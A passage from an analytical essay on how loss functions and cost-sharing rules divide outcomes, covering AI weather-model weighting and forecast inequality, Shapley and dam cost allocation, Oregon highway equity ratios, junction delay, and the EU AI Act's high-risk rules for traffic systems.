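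Many newer models produce a set of possible forecasts, called an ensemble, and train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is what happened, X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, and E is the average over such draws. Lower scores are better. The first term penalises distance from y, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts differ from one another. In the two-town example, an ensemble in which half the forecasts put all the rain on one town and half on the other scores 10 − 5 = 5 for each town. If every forecast is 10 mm, the score is 10. Smoothing therefore no longer improves the score, and the ensemble correctly shows an even chance of 20 mm in each town.

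Nordhagen, Haugen and Ingstad (2025), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid*, had to add a second term to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to get realistic spatial patterns, and their model still underestimated the peak winds in a storm. CRPS also does not specify whose weather should count most. The model in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) is trained on CRPS, with each error multiplied by area.

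### Who gets the better forecast

In *SAFE*, Masi and Balestriero (2025) compared six AI models' forecasts for 2020 with ERA5, which they treated as the truth, and grouped the errors by country, region and income group. For forecasts two days ahead or more, every model had larger errors in richer countries. For temperature roughly 1.5 km up, the gap between the income groups with GraphCast's smallest and largest errors grew from 0.09 °C at two days to 0.7 °C at five and 2.1 °C at ten.

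This seems to contradict Linsenmeier and Shrader's *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, which covers physics-based models. They found that, on average, rich countries get better temperature forecasts a week ahead than poor countries get for the next day.

This is probably partly because many poor countries are in the tropics, where temperature varies little from day to day and even a poor forecast can't be off by many degrees. It also matters that forecasts are scored against ERA5, which is partly guesswork where instruments are sparse, so a model can match it closely while missing the real weather. Russo (2026) reports that when researchers in Kenya checked GraphCast against more than 100 weather stations across Africa, its errors in temperature and rainfall were about twice those typical of Europe.

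ECMWF now runs an AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. Olivetti and Messori (2025), in *Whose weather is it?*, found that AIFS was better than the physics-based model across most regions and income groups, but that the improvements were most common in densely populated, high-income areas.

*Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025), a later analysis of temperature near the ground in summer 2025, gives a less clear result. In the northern mid-latitudes, AIFS beat the physics-based model at roughly 60% to 80% of grid points, depending on lead time and type of area. Flat terrain made a clear difference. Income and urban areas had weaker effects, and the advantage was if anything slightly less common in rich places. The two analyses used different reference data, and the second covers only one season, so it is too early to say that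 AI forecasting favours the rich.

Neither result suggests that area weights have left cities with bad forecasts. Olivetti and Messori found that AIFS improved most in crowded places, where one would expect it to improve least if the weights had this effect.

### Too few instruments, or the wrong weights

There is good evidence that forecast accuracy depends partly on instruments. Linsenmeier and Shrader attribute the accuracy gap between rich and poor countries partly to weather that is inherently harder to predict in poor countries, and partly to fewer weather stations and balloons and less reliable reporting there. A data review could find this shortage of observations only by counting the stations behind the ERA5 reanalysis, because ERA5 itself has a value in every cell and would pass a completeness check.

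Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effect of better data in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*. They trained two nearly identical global models, one of which also learned from a detailed US analysis that draws on more American stations. For temperature near the ground in the United States, that model could forecast 66 hours further ahead with the same accuracy as the other's one-day forecasts. In Europe, where both models had learned from the same data, their accuracy did not differ significantly.

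No published study appears to have trained the same weather model on the same data twice, once with errors weighted by area and once with errors weighted by population or income. Olivetti and Messori write that disparities in AI models often stem from "passive design decisions", including weighting schemes. They suggest giving extra weight to places where the models now perform badly, but have not tested how much difference this would make.

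The closest available tests, which changed how much each place counts in the loss, found small effects. Weighted by area, the American region in Smith and colleagues' model makes up 3.4% of the loss. Raising its share to between 10% and 30% changed little, and 50% was too high. *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales* (2023) compared models trained with and without area weights to correct forecasts made weeks ahead. The differences were small, and the largest gains were in the tropics, where the weights had increased. These results fit the argument that a flexible enough network does not have to sacrifice accuracy in one place for accuracy in another.

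Evidence on the effect of the vertical weights is mixed. GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures. It mostly fell short in the stratosphere, where its training objective gives the least weight to errors. That could be because of the weights, or because the stratosphere is hard to learn. Smith and colleagues found that giving the surface priority over the upper atmosphere, as GraphCast does, either made no difference or made forecasts worse.

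A study of climate rather than weather shows that the loss alone can redistribute error. Yik and Silva (2024), in *Enforcing Equity in Neural Climate Emulators*, trained networks to imitate a climate model's projections for 2080 to 2100. The "truth" was a simulation, so a shortage of instruments could not explain uneven errors. They divided the world's land into five groups by human development index, a measure that combines income, health and education, and used the loss

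L = αP + (1 − α) · MSE

where MSE is the ordinary mean squared error, P is the standard deviation of the five groups' errors divided by their mean, and α sets the priority of equality. For the difference between day and night temperatures, setting α to 0.1 improved P by 32% and raised the overall error by 8%.

Errors fell where predictions had been poor and rose where they had been good. As with the Gini coefficient in Deventer, P can improve just because somebody's result gets worse. Each group also contains a fifth of the land cells rather than a fifth of the people, so even this loss does not count people equally.

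### The case for counting by area

Weather over empty ocean later reaches towns. A weather system moving at 10 metres a second covers about 860 km a day, so one that is 4,000 km out at sea can arrive within five days. A model that neglected the ocean would soon make bad forecasts for the coast. For the same reason, *Regional data-driven weather modeling with a global stretched-grid* (2024) embeds a detailed Nordic grid in a global model, so that weather can move into and out of the region.

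This argument supports giving the ocean substantial weight, but it doesn't show that the weight should be exactly proportional to its area. GraphCast trains on forecasts of up to three days, so even a loss that counted only errors in towns would reward accuracy about 2,600 km upwind, where mistakes would affect a town's forecast by the third day. That loss would not reward accuracy over ocean farther away, although conditions there matter for a forecast ten days ahead.

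Population is also a questionable measure of need. Russo reports that 95% of agriculture in sub-Saharan Africa depends on sufficient rainfall, but a loss weighted by population would favour cities over the fields that feed them. Small islands in the path of cyclones would get almost no weight. Weighting by area at least keeps errors in remote places from counting less because few people live there.

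A forecaster could keep the area weights while the model learns the physics, then continue training with different weights for a particular purpose. The study of forecasts made weeks ahead suggests doing this for specific regions, and a weather service could do the same for farmland or flood plains.

National weather services already favour their own public by using finer resolution for their own region. Nordhagen and colleagues' model has grid points 2.5 km apart in the Nordic region and 31 km apart elsewhere, which gives the region about 150 times as many points per square kilometre. A Norwegian service developed the model, and few people would object to that service putting Norway first. A global model has no obvious public to favour, and weighting errors by area can look like a way to avoid choosing one.

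## Dividing a shared cost: runways, dams and highways

The objectives of traffic lights, navigation apps and weather models distribute waiting, traffic and errors among groups, but their designers seldom write down how much each group should bear. When several parties pay for one facility, someone has to write down each party's share, because each gets a bill. Cost allocation means dividing the total cost according to a stated rule. Economists and engineers have developed several such rules, many of them for runways, dams and roads, and have given reasons why each might be fair.

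The joint cost is the hardest part to divide because no party causes it alone. Suppose a small aircraft needs a runway costing $6 million and a large one needs a longer runway costing $12 million. They can share the longer runway for $12 million instead of using two separate runways for $18 million. Sharing saves $6 million, but even perfect records of the construction work would not determine who should get the saving.

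### Three aircraft, one runway

*Airport Problems* (2014) surveys research on sharing the cost of facilities where meeting the greatest need also meets every smaller need at no extra cost. Suppose small, medium and large aircraft need runways costing $6 million, $9 million and $12 million. The airport builds the longest runway, and the three types of aircraft must together cover its $12 million cost.

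Proportional shares are the easiest to explain, but someone has to decide what they are proportional to. If each type of aircraft pays in proportion to the cost of its own runway, they pay 2.7, 4 and 5.3. If each pays in proportion to its landings, and small aircraft make 80% of them, small aircraft pay 9.6 and would do better to leave and build their own runway for 6.

The core rules out bills like that. A division is in the core if no party, and no group of parties, pays more than it would for a facility of its own. Nobody then has a reason to leave, and nobody subsidises anyone else. In this example, small aircraft pay at most 6, and small and medium aircraft together pay at most 9, so large aircraft pay at least 3. These limits still allow very different bills. Large aircraft could pay the whole 12, or they could pay 3 while small aircraft pay 6 and medium aircraft pay 3. The core limits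 how badly any party can be treated, as a maximum wait at a traffic light does, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining divisions to use.

One way to choose within the core is the nucleolus, which makes the smallest saving that any group gets from sharing as large as possible. Here it gives charges of 3, 3 and 6, so medium aircraft pay no more than small ones despite needing a longer runway.

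The Shapley value takes another approach. It charges each party the average cost it adds over all orders in which the parties could join.

| Order of joining | Small adds | Medium adds | Large adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium, large | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Small, large, medium | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Medium, small, large | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Medium, large, small | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Large, small, medium | 0 | 0 | 12 |
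| Large, medium, small | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

There is a shortcut. All three types need the first stretch of runway, which costs 6, so each pays 2 for it. Medium and large aircraft split the next stretch, which costs 3, and large aircraft pay for the last stretch alone. The totals are again 2, 3.5 and 6.5. With n parties in order of need and costs c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ, party i pays

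xᵢ = Σₖ (cₖ − cₖ₋₁) / (n − k + 1)

where the sum runs from k = 1 to i, and c₀ is zero. Someone had already proposed this rule for landing charges when *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* showed that it always gives the Shapley value.

### Why the Shapley value, and for whom

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

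- The shares add up to the total cost.
- Two parties that add the same cost to every group pay the same.
- A party that never adds any cost pays nothing.
- If a bill has two items, dividing each item and adding up the shares gives the same result as dividing the whole bill.

The last condition is convenient for accounting, but it isn't obviously about fairness. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young showed that the same rule follows if the last two conditions are replaced by one with a clearer appeal, which is that a party's share must not fall if the cost it adds rises for some groups and falls for none. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited* shows that the Shapley value is also the only rule with a set of properties that seem natural for runways in particular.

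Young also found that, with five or more parties, no rule can both always choose a division in the core when one exists and guarantee that nobody's bill falls because a group they belong to has become more expensive to serve. The Shapley value gives that guarantee but can fall outside the core, although it never does for runways.

These proofs are only as persuasive as their axioms. An air ambulance and a private jet that need the same runway pay the same, because the axioms refer only to costs. A city that wanted to treat them differently would have to reject the second axiom or change what counts as a cost.

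The axioms also don't determine who the parties are. In the example above, each type of aircraft is one party. Suppose instead that each landing is a party, and that of 100 landings, 90 are by small aircraft, 9 by medium ones and 1 by a large one. All 100 landings share the first 6 of the cost, the 10 medium and large landings share the next 3, and the large aircraft pays the last 3 alone. A small aircraft then pays 0.06 per landing, a medium one 0.36 and the large one 3.36. Small aircraft together pay 5.4 instead of 2. Both divisions are Shapley values and meet all four conditions.

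### Dams and their benefits

Another rule, separable costs and remaining benefits, grew out of American dam projects that served several purposes, such as those of the Tennessee Valley Authority. It accounts for both the cost and the benefit of serving each purpose.

Suppose a dam for flood control, navigation and electric power costs $120 million. It would cost $100 million without flood control, $110 million without navigation and $80 million without power. The separable cost of a purpose is what the project would save by dropping it. Each purpose pays its own separable cost, which leaves a joint cost of $50 million. The rule divides this joint cost in proportion to remaining benefits. A purpose's benefit counts only up to the cost of a separate project, since nobody needs to pay more than that, and its remaining benefit is that amount minus its separable cost. Flood control and power are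 worth more than their separate projects would cost, but navigation is worth only $20 million.

| $ million | Flood control | Navigation | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a separate project | 50 | 40 | 80 | |
| Benefit, up to that cost | 50 | 20 | 80 | |
| Separable cost | 20 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Remaining benefit | 30 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Share of the joint cost | 18.75 | 6.25 | 25 | 50 |
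| Total bill | 38.75 | 16.25 | 65 | 120 |

If the two-purpose dams cost the amounts above, the Shapley value charges 35, 25 and 60. Navigation would pay 25 for a benefit of 20, so its supporters would refuse. The dam rule avoids this because it never charges a purpose more than its benefit, as long as the whole project is worthwhile.

The dam rule's weakness is that somebody has to estimate the benefits. If navigation were worth 40, its bill would be 25 instead of 16.25, so the agency in charge of navigation has a reason to report a low figure. The runway needs no such estimates if we assume that each type of aircraft values landing at least as much as its own runway would cost. The dam rule then gives shares of about 2.3, 3.4 and 6.4. These are close to the Shapley shares, so for the runway, the choice between the two rules matters less than the choice between dividing the cost among types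 and dividing it among landings.

### Charging trucks for bridges and cars for lanes

American governments apply similar reasoning to roads. A highway cost allocation study estimates how much of the road budget each vehicle class is responsible for and compares that with what the class pays in taxes and fees. The usual measure is the equity ratio, a class's share of payments divided by its share of costs. In an example from the Federal Highway Administration's *Cost Allocation Study Final Report*, a class that pays 20% of the revenue and is responsible for 18% of the costs has a ratio of 1.11, so it overpays by 11%.

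Oregon has carried out such studies since 1937. The most recent, *Highway Cost Allocation Study* (Kitchen, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), divides the state's road spending for the two years from July 2025. It treats a new bridge much like a runway. It estimates the cost of a bridge that can support itself, withstand wind, floods and earthquakes, and carry only light vehicles. All vehicles share that cost in proportion to the miles they drive. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds share the extra cost of making the bridge strong enough for trucks of up to 50,000 pounds, and so on through three more steps. This division is the Shapley value with each vehicle-mile as a party.

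Other costs need different measures. For pavement, an engineering model estimates how much damage a vehicle does from its weight and number of axles. For new lanes, Kitchen and colleagues use miles driven at peak times, and count a truck as several cars because it takes up more of the road. They acknowledge that this assumes time is worth the same whatever the type of vehicle, the purpose of the trip or the number of people on board. Using vehicle delay as the objective for a traffic light involves the same assumption.

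Heavy vehicles are responsible for 74% of spending on preservation, which is mostly repaving, but only 14% of spending on modernization, which adds capacity. The ratio therefore depends partly on what the state decides to build.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Highway Cost Allocation Study* (1997) used broadly the same approach to forecast payments and costs for 2000. Cars had a ratio of 1.0, and pickups and vans 1.4. Combination trucks (a tractor pulling one or more trailers) had a ratio of 0.9 overall, ranging from 1.6 for the lightest to 0.5 for the heaviest. Buses had a ratio of 0.1, an underpayment of about $225 per bus per year. The ratio does not account for any car trips that buses replace.

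Pickups and vans overpaid by $1.6 billion because they burn more fuel than cars while causing about the same road costs. Among cars, one that gets 40 miles per gallon paid about 65% of its share, and one that gets 15 paid two-thirds more than its share. The Federal Highway Administration notes that a tax on mileage would remove this difference, but would also remove the fuel tax's reward for using less fuel. The equity ratio measures how closely payments match road costs and doesn't include the objective of saving fuel.

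Even deciding who causes a cost can require a judgement. The same study charged trucks for none of the spending on public transport, on the grounds that cars, pickups and vans in cities make it necessary. This treats the drivers of those vehicles, rather than transit passengers, as the cause of the spending. That is defensible, since transit relieves crowded roads, but one could equally charge the passengers, and neither choice follows from traffic counts.

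Oregon's study divides costs by cause, whereas the dam rule partly divides them by benefit. The study's reason is that nobody can measure the benefit of a trip directly, and it can differ between two identical-looking vehicles on the same road, while road wear is easier to estimate. That reason is practical, and someone who believes people should pay according to what they gain, or what they can afford, would still consider the result unfair.

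### Oregon's truckers

In 1999, Oregon voters added a rule to the state constitution that requires light and heavy vehicles to pay shares that are "fair and proportionate" to the costs each group causes. The state must review the shares every two years and adjust taxes if necessary. Kitchen and colleagues' results cover vehicles that pay the full fees.

| Declared weight (pounds) | Share of costs | Share of payments | Equity ratio |
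|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 70.9% | 63.4% | 0.89 |
| 10,001–26,000 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 1.13 |
| 26,001–78,000 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| 78,001–80,000 | 15.8% | 22.4% | 1.42 |
| 80,001–104,000 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.98 |
| 104,001–105,500 | 2.4% | 4.7% | 1.98 |
| Over 105,500 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.26 |

Heavy vehicles, those over 10,000 pounds, have a ratio of 1.26 as a group, and light vehicles have a ratio of 0.89. The constitution mentions only these two groups, so tax changes could satisfy it while the heaviest trucks still paid a quarter of their share and others paid twice theirs. Trucks declared at 80,000 pounds overpay partly because many truckers don't know in advance how heavy their loads will be, so they declare the higher weight and then often drive at a lower one.

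The result has caused years of argument. Transport Topics' *Oregon Trucking Association Sues State Over Excess Taxation* reports that the association and three companies used the state's own studies to sue it over what they estimated was $528,000 a day in excess taxes on heavy trucks. Willamette Week's *Rural truckers are paying too much* (2025) reports that in February 2025, after economists presented new results to the state senate's finance committee, the committee's chair called the state's efforts to balance the two groups a "shell game".

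The committee heard that the imbalance was getting worse. In the January version of *Highway Cost Allocation Study* (2025), heavy vehicles were responsible for 26.7% of costs and paid 36.5% of revenue. The ratio of their revenue share to their cost share was about 1.37, up from 1.32 in the study two years earlier. State officials then noticed mistakes in the list of projects. It included public transport and electric-vehicle projects that the highway fund cannot pay for, and it counted the full cost of projects financed by borrowing instead of the repayments due in the two-year study period. The corrected study in May raised heavy vehicles' share of costs to 29.1% and lowered the ratio to 1.26, so the imbalance now appeared to be shrinking, although the taxes trucks paid and the damage they did had not changed.

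A data review could have caught the errors in the list. Better data from sensors that weigh moving vehicles also helped reduce heavy vehicles' share of pavement costs from 89% in the 2021 study to 75% in 2025, by showing more accurately which vehicles use which roads. When Oregon State University researchers checked the model with actual figures in place of forecasts, some cost shares changed by more than 5%.

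Oregon chose to divide planned spending instead of the damage vehicles do, and reviewing the data would not call that choice into question. If the state puts off repaving, trucks' share of spending falls even though they wear out the road as fast as before. If Oregon spent another $100 million a year on preservation, divided between light and heavy vehicles as it is now, the ratio for heavy vehicles would fall from 1.26 to about 1.17. Part of what truckers describe as overpayment may therefore be money for repairs that the state has postponed. Kitchen and colleagues concede that the arguments for dividing full costs are convincing, but say that full costs are harder to estimate.

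Politicians have since tried to make the correction more automatic. A 2025 Oregon bill proposed refunds for truckers and a cut in either truck or fuel taxes whenever a study found that one group was overpaying and lawmakers did not act. Another measure, HB 3991, includes a process for such cuts. It also raised fuel taxes and vehicle fees, but opponents forced a referendum on those increases. According to Land Line, a truckers' magazine, the new truck tax tables took effect anyway. Legislative analysts expected some imbalance to return whatever the outcome of the vote, because the road fund would receive less than the law had assumed.

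### Noise, smoke and other people's time

Truckers and car owners can argue over the ratio because both are in the table, but the table leaves out people who live beside the road. Kitchen and colleagues exclude the costs of congestion, greenhouse gases and damage to public health, as most state studies do. They acknowledge the argument that charges that ignore these costs encourage too much driving, but they leave the costs out because they are hard to quantify and could make the study less accurate.

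The studies also follow a state committee's 1996 recommendation to exclude social costs until Oregon charges drivers for them. This is rather circular, since estimating a cost is usually the first step towards charging for it. In 2009 the legislature ordered a separate study that would include congestion and greenhouse gases. It appeared in 2011, but the studies used to determine whether taxes are fair still leave these costs out.

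In the federal study, which went further, the U.S. Department of Transportation estimated the cost of crashes, congestion and noise at $406 billion for 2000. Crashes made up 84% of this, congestion 15% and noise 1%. Road users bore about 88% of the total, at least initially, leaving some $50 billion for everyone else. The figures exclude air pollution because those estimates were not ready. The Federal Highway Administration's *Addendum to the 1997 Federal Highway Cost Allocation Study Final Report* (2000) covered it almost three years later. The department did not estimate the cost of climate change, because the uncertainty was too great.

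The 88% figure depends on treating all road users as one party, so that congestion is a cost drivers impose on themselves. If each driver is a separate party, most of the delay a driver causes falls on other people, including some who drive little. The department used this second view when it calculated efficient charges, and argued that drivers should pay for costs they otherwise ignore when deciding whether to make a trip. But the equity ratios, which measure whether the system is fair, compare payments only with spending on roads.

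The first federal highway cost allocation study since 1997 is under way. A 2021 law requires it to determine the direct costs of highway use for each type of user, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Cost Allocation Study (HCAS) Transportation Pooled Fund* (2026). If "direct" means what governments spend, the main result will again leave out costs to residents.

### Who is responsible for the delay at a junction?

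The same rules can divide delay instead of money. At the hypothetical junction used earlier to compare objectives, the timing that minimizes vehicle delay still leaves 14,286 vehicle-seconds of it an hour. The side road carries a third of the vehicles but has 71% of the delay.

Suppose the two roads are the parties. If only one had traffic, its light could stay green and nobody would wait. So whichever road joins first adds no waiting, and the other adds all 14,286. Averaging over both orders makes each road responsible for half. Different rules or choices of parties give different answers.

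| Division of 14,286 vehicle-seconds | Main road | Side road |
|---|---|---|
| Delay that each road bears | 4,082 (29%) | 10,204 (71%) |
| Shapley value, each road a party | 7,143 (50%) | 7,143 (50%) |
| Shapley value, each vehicle a party | 4,762 (33%) | 9,524 (67%) |
| In proportion to vehicles | 9,524 (67%) | 4,762 (33%) |
| In proportion to people in vehicles | 5,542 (39%) | 8,744 (61%) |

The side road's share of the delay ranges from a third to two-thirds across the rows, although every row uses the same exact counts. An equal split will seem natural to someone who thinks of the junction as a meeting of two neighbourhoods, but not to someone who thinks of it as 900 separate drivers.

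No division of this delay is in the core. Each road would have no delay by itself, so any positive share is more than it would bear alone. Aircraft save money by sharing a runway, whereas sharing a junction only delays traffic on both roads. The core tests whether a group would do better by leaving, which is of little use when drivers can't stop sharing the junction.

The third row of the table is the most surprising, since counting vehicles individually doubles the side road's share compared with simply dividing by their number. To calculate it, one adds the vehicles in random order, retimes the lights for the least total delay after each, and averages what each vehicle adds. With this many vehicles, the traffic at any stage is close to two main-road vehicles for every side-road vehicle. At the full flows, an extra vehicle adds

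d / (1 − y)

seconds to the total, where d is the average wait on its road and y is the road's flow divided by its saturation flow. That is 10.2 seconds on the main road and 40.8 on the side road.

Of the 40.8 seconds, 34 are the side-road driver's own wait and 6.8 fall on somebody else. The driver waits so long because the objective favours the busier road, and the calculation then counts that wait as delay the driver has caused. Calculating who causes delay is therefore not a neutral check on an objective that has already determined how the lights respond to each vehicle.

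Causing a cost or a delay is also different from bearing it. On the highway, trucks cause most of the pavement damage, but everyone who pays road taxes funds the repairs, so the study can compare who causes the cost with who bears it. At the junction, neither road's share under the half-and-half division matches the delay it is responsible for. The side road bears 3,061 vehicle-seconds an hour too many.

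### Adding people who are not in the table

Pedestrians have no share in any row of the table. If 300 people an hour cross the main road, they wait a total of about 8,500 seconds under this timing, in addition to the 14,286 seconds. Applying the rules would not reveal this omission, because each rule only divides a cost that has already been measured among parties that have already been chosen.

Suppose the city makes pedestrians a third party, counts a second of their time the same as a second of a vehicle's, and retimes the lights to minimise the new total, which comes to 21,154 seconds. The average wait drops from 28 seconds to 18 for pedestrians and from 34 to 22 on the side road, because pedestrians cross the main road while the side road has a green light. Under the Shapley value, the main road is now responsible for 54% of the delay, the side road for 25% and pedestrians for 21%. The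 main road has the largest share because it conflicts with both the side road and pedestrians, who don't conflict with each other.

However, becoming a party gives people a share of the responsibility as well as a place in the calculation. In the earlier example of a navigation app that sends 600 cars an hour through a town, residents lose the equivalent of 24 hours. If the parties are the drivers and the residents, the harm occurs only when both are present, so the Shapley value assigns half to each, which makes residents responsible for 12 hours because they live next to the road.

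The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that harm of this kind always has two sides, and using the Shapley value applies that idea literally. Most people would object that the residents have done nothing wrong. A city can respect that objection by counting the 24 hours as a cost but dividing it among the drivers alone. Before applying any rule, it has to decide that residents have a right to a quiet street and that drivers have no equal right to use it as a shortcut. That decision can't be derived from the mathematics, since the harm is the same size either way.

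### Time is hard to pay back

The most serious objection to dividing delay like money is that people can't easily give back lost time. An airport that overcharges small aircraft can issue refunds, as the Oregon bill proposed doing for truckers, but a driver who has waited 34 seconds at a red light can't get that time back from the drivers who went first.

A runway costs 12 however the airlines split the bill, but setting the lights to divide waiting more fairly usually increases the total. To make each road bear half of the delay, the city would have to lengthen the main road's red from 28.6 to 38.7 seconds, which would raise total delay by 5%. Dividing the delay in proportion to vehicles would produce the equal waits of the first comparison, with 17% more total delay.

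Money could make up for it in principle. If an hour of a vehicle's time is worth $20, the side road's excess comes to $17 an hour. Each main-road driver would owe about 3 cents, and each side-road vehicle would receive about 6 cents. Collecting the money would probably cost more than the payments are worth. A bus with 40 passengers would also receive the same 6 cents as a car, and the payment would not satisfy anyone who missed a train because of the light.

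A city could also make up for drivers' lost time on a side road, for instance by favouring that road at another hour. This works reasonably well for commuters who pass the same junction every day, but it doesn't help a visitor or someone whose only trip of the week is to a hospital appointment.

These problems weaken the case for using a cost-sharing rule to time the lights, but they do much less to weaken the case for using one to check the timing. Oregon's truckers never got agreement on the right ratio, and the published ratio changed by a tenth within months. They could still sue the state over it, because the constitution names the parties and the state publishes what each party pays and the costs it is responsible for. Drivers on a side road and pedestrians waiting to cross usually have no such figures to dispute.

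## What European AI law asks about data and about objectives

The European Union's AI Act could supply some of the missing figures for traffic lights. The Act became law in 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which is the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market. The rest fall on the deployer, which for a traffic light is usually the city or road authority. One duty is to document what the system optimises. But few traffic systems are likely to count as high-risk, and the public has no right to see the documents.

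### When a traffic light is high-risk

Under the Act, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A controller trained by reinforcement learning easily fits this definition. It is less clear whether SCATS does, because it applies rules that engineers wrote by hand. If it doesn't, the Act does not cover it.

One of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act is as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including road traffic. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act so that a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only optimises performance or makes a service more efficient does not qualify, unless its malfunction would endanger health and safety.

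A timing optimiser is therefore high-risk because of what could happen if it malfunctions. The delays it causes on a side road when it works correctly don't affect the classification. A program that controls the lights directly could give two crossing roads green at once, or end a walking phase while people are still in the road. If separate hardware blocks conflicting greens and enforces minimum crossing times, a malfunction might cause only queues, and the provider could argue that the optimiser is not a safety component.

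The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of high-risk systems, including one that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights and another that communicates with road users and can put some of them ahead of others. The draft presents this prioritisation as an advantage because it improves "traffic flow on busy roads", and lists collisions, gridlock and blocked ambulances as the dangers. A platform that analyses traffic without directly changing anything is not high-risk under the draft. The Commission also tells assessors to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm, which supports the argument about separate hardware.

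The Commission interprets the law as treating a traffic system as high-risk only if its operator is a critical entity, meaning an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under a separate directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system falls outside the category when any other body uses it. Two neighbouring cities could therefore run identical controllers, and the high-risk duties would apply in only one of them.

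| System | Likely classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained controller that switches the lights, run by a critical entity | High-risk | A malfunction could cause collisions |
| The same controller, run by another authority | Not high-risk | The operator is not a critical entity |
| Optimiser behind separate safety hardware | Open to argument | A malfunction might cause only delay |
| Green Light | Not high-risk | Engineers make every change |
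| Navigation app | Probably not high-risk | It optimises drivers' travel time |
| AI weather model | Not high-risk as such | Annex III does not list weather forecasting |

These classifications could change. The Commission published its draft in May 2026, before the amendment became law, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

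### Data that suit the stated purpose

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to review their data. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, includes the amended text in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must state what it assumes the data measure, look for gaps, and check for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

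Whether data are complete depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. Loop counts from every lane are complete if the purpose is to reduce vehicle delay, but not if it is to manage a junction for everyone who uses it. Promotional material also helps define that purpose, so a provider that advertised benefits for all road users would find it hard to defend a dataset that covers only cars.

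Article 10 also requires the data to have suitable statistical properties, where applicable, for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. At the hypothetical junction used earlier to compare objectives, bus passengers are 43% of the people in vehicles, but buses are 2% of the vehicles. A strict reviewer could object that vehicle counts represent bus passengers badly. But adding passenger numbers to the dataset would not shorten the passengers' wait, because a controller that minimises vehicle delay does not use those numbers.

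The Act particularly emphasises biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a fifth of the drivers on the side road tire of waiting and take another route. The detectors correctly report 240 vehicles an hour instead of 300. The controller still minimises vehicle delay, so it lengthens the side road's red from 71 to 76 seconds, and the remaining drivers wait 37.5 seconds on average instead of 34.0. Article 10 probably does not cover this, because a few extra seconds in a car rarely affect anyone's safety or fundamental rights. The extra wait could matter if the side road led to a district where most residents belonged to an ethnic minority.

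For a system developed without training, only the test data have to meet these standards. Flowtack, the controller in Deventer, may be such a system. If so, the input from its live detectors matters more than any dataset. Under the Act, a city that deploys such a system and controls its input data must ensure that the data are relevant and representative for the intended purpose.

### When a sensor misses someone

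Some of the worst waits come from bad data. Many controllers skip a direction when their detectors register nobody. If a detector misses a cyclist on a side road, the cyclist may have to wait until a car triggers the green. The quietest direction at the junction in Deventer has about ten vehicles an hour, so the wait on a road like that would average about six minutes if cars arrive at random. Changing the objective would not help, because the controller cannot count the waiting time of someone it has not detected.

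A check of data and logs can also find the fault on Powell Boulevard in Portland, where green extensions came late. With push-buttons like those in Deventer, the same press can stand for one person or a school class, and no check can remove that limit. The extra weight that Flowtack's designers gave pedestrians is therefore only a rough correction.

At the hypothetical junction, where every direction gets a green in each cycle, faulty data and a narrow objective can be compared directly. Suppose 300 people an hour cross the main road, a camera counts p of them, and the controller gives a pedestrian's second the same weight as a vehicle's. It then minimises

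5r₁² + 2r₂² + pr₂²/180

where r₁ and r₂ are the red times for the main road and the side road, which add up to 100 seconds. The last term is the pedestrians' delay, since they cross while the side road has green.

| | Pedestrians' average wait (s) | Side road (s) | Main road (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective counts pedestrians, camera detects all of them | 18.5 | 22.2 | 14.9 |
| Objective counts pedestrians, camera misses half | 22.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 |
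| Objective leaves pedestrians out | 28.3 | 34.0 | 6.8 |

Repairing the camera saves each pedestrian about four seconds. Adding pedestrians to the objective saves almost six seconds even with the faulty camera, and almost ten with a good one. Drivers on the side road benefit from both changes.

Who is affected by a missed detection also depends on the junction. In this example, people the camera misses wait no longer than the others, because everybody crosses on the same green. At a crossing that turns green only on demand, the missed person alone is affected. If a camera there misses children or wheelchair users more often than other people, Article 10 is well suited to the problem, because the error affects safety and could amount to discrimination.

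### Risks to safety and rights

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

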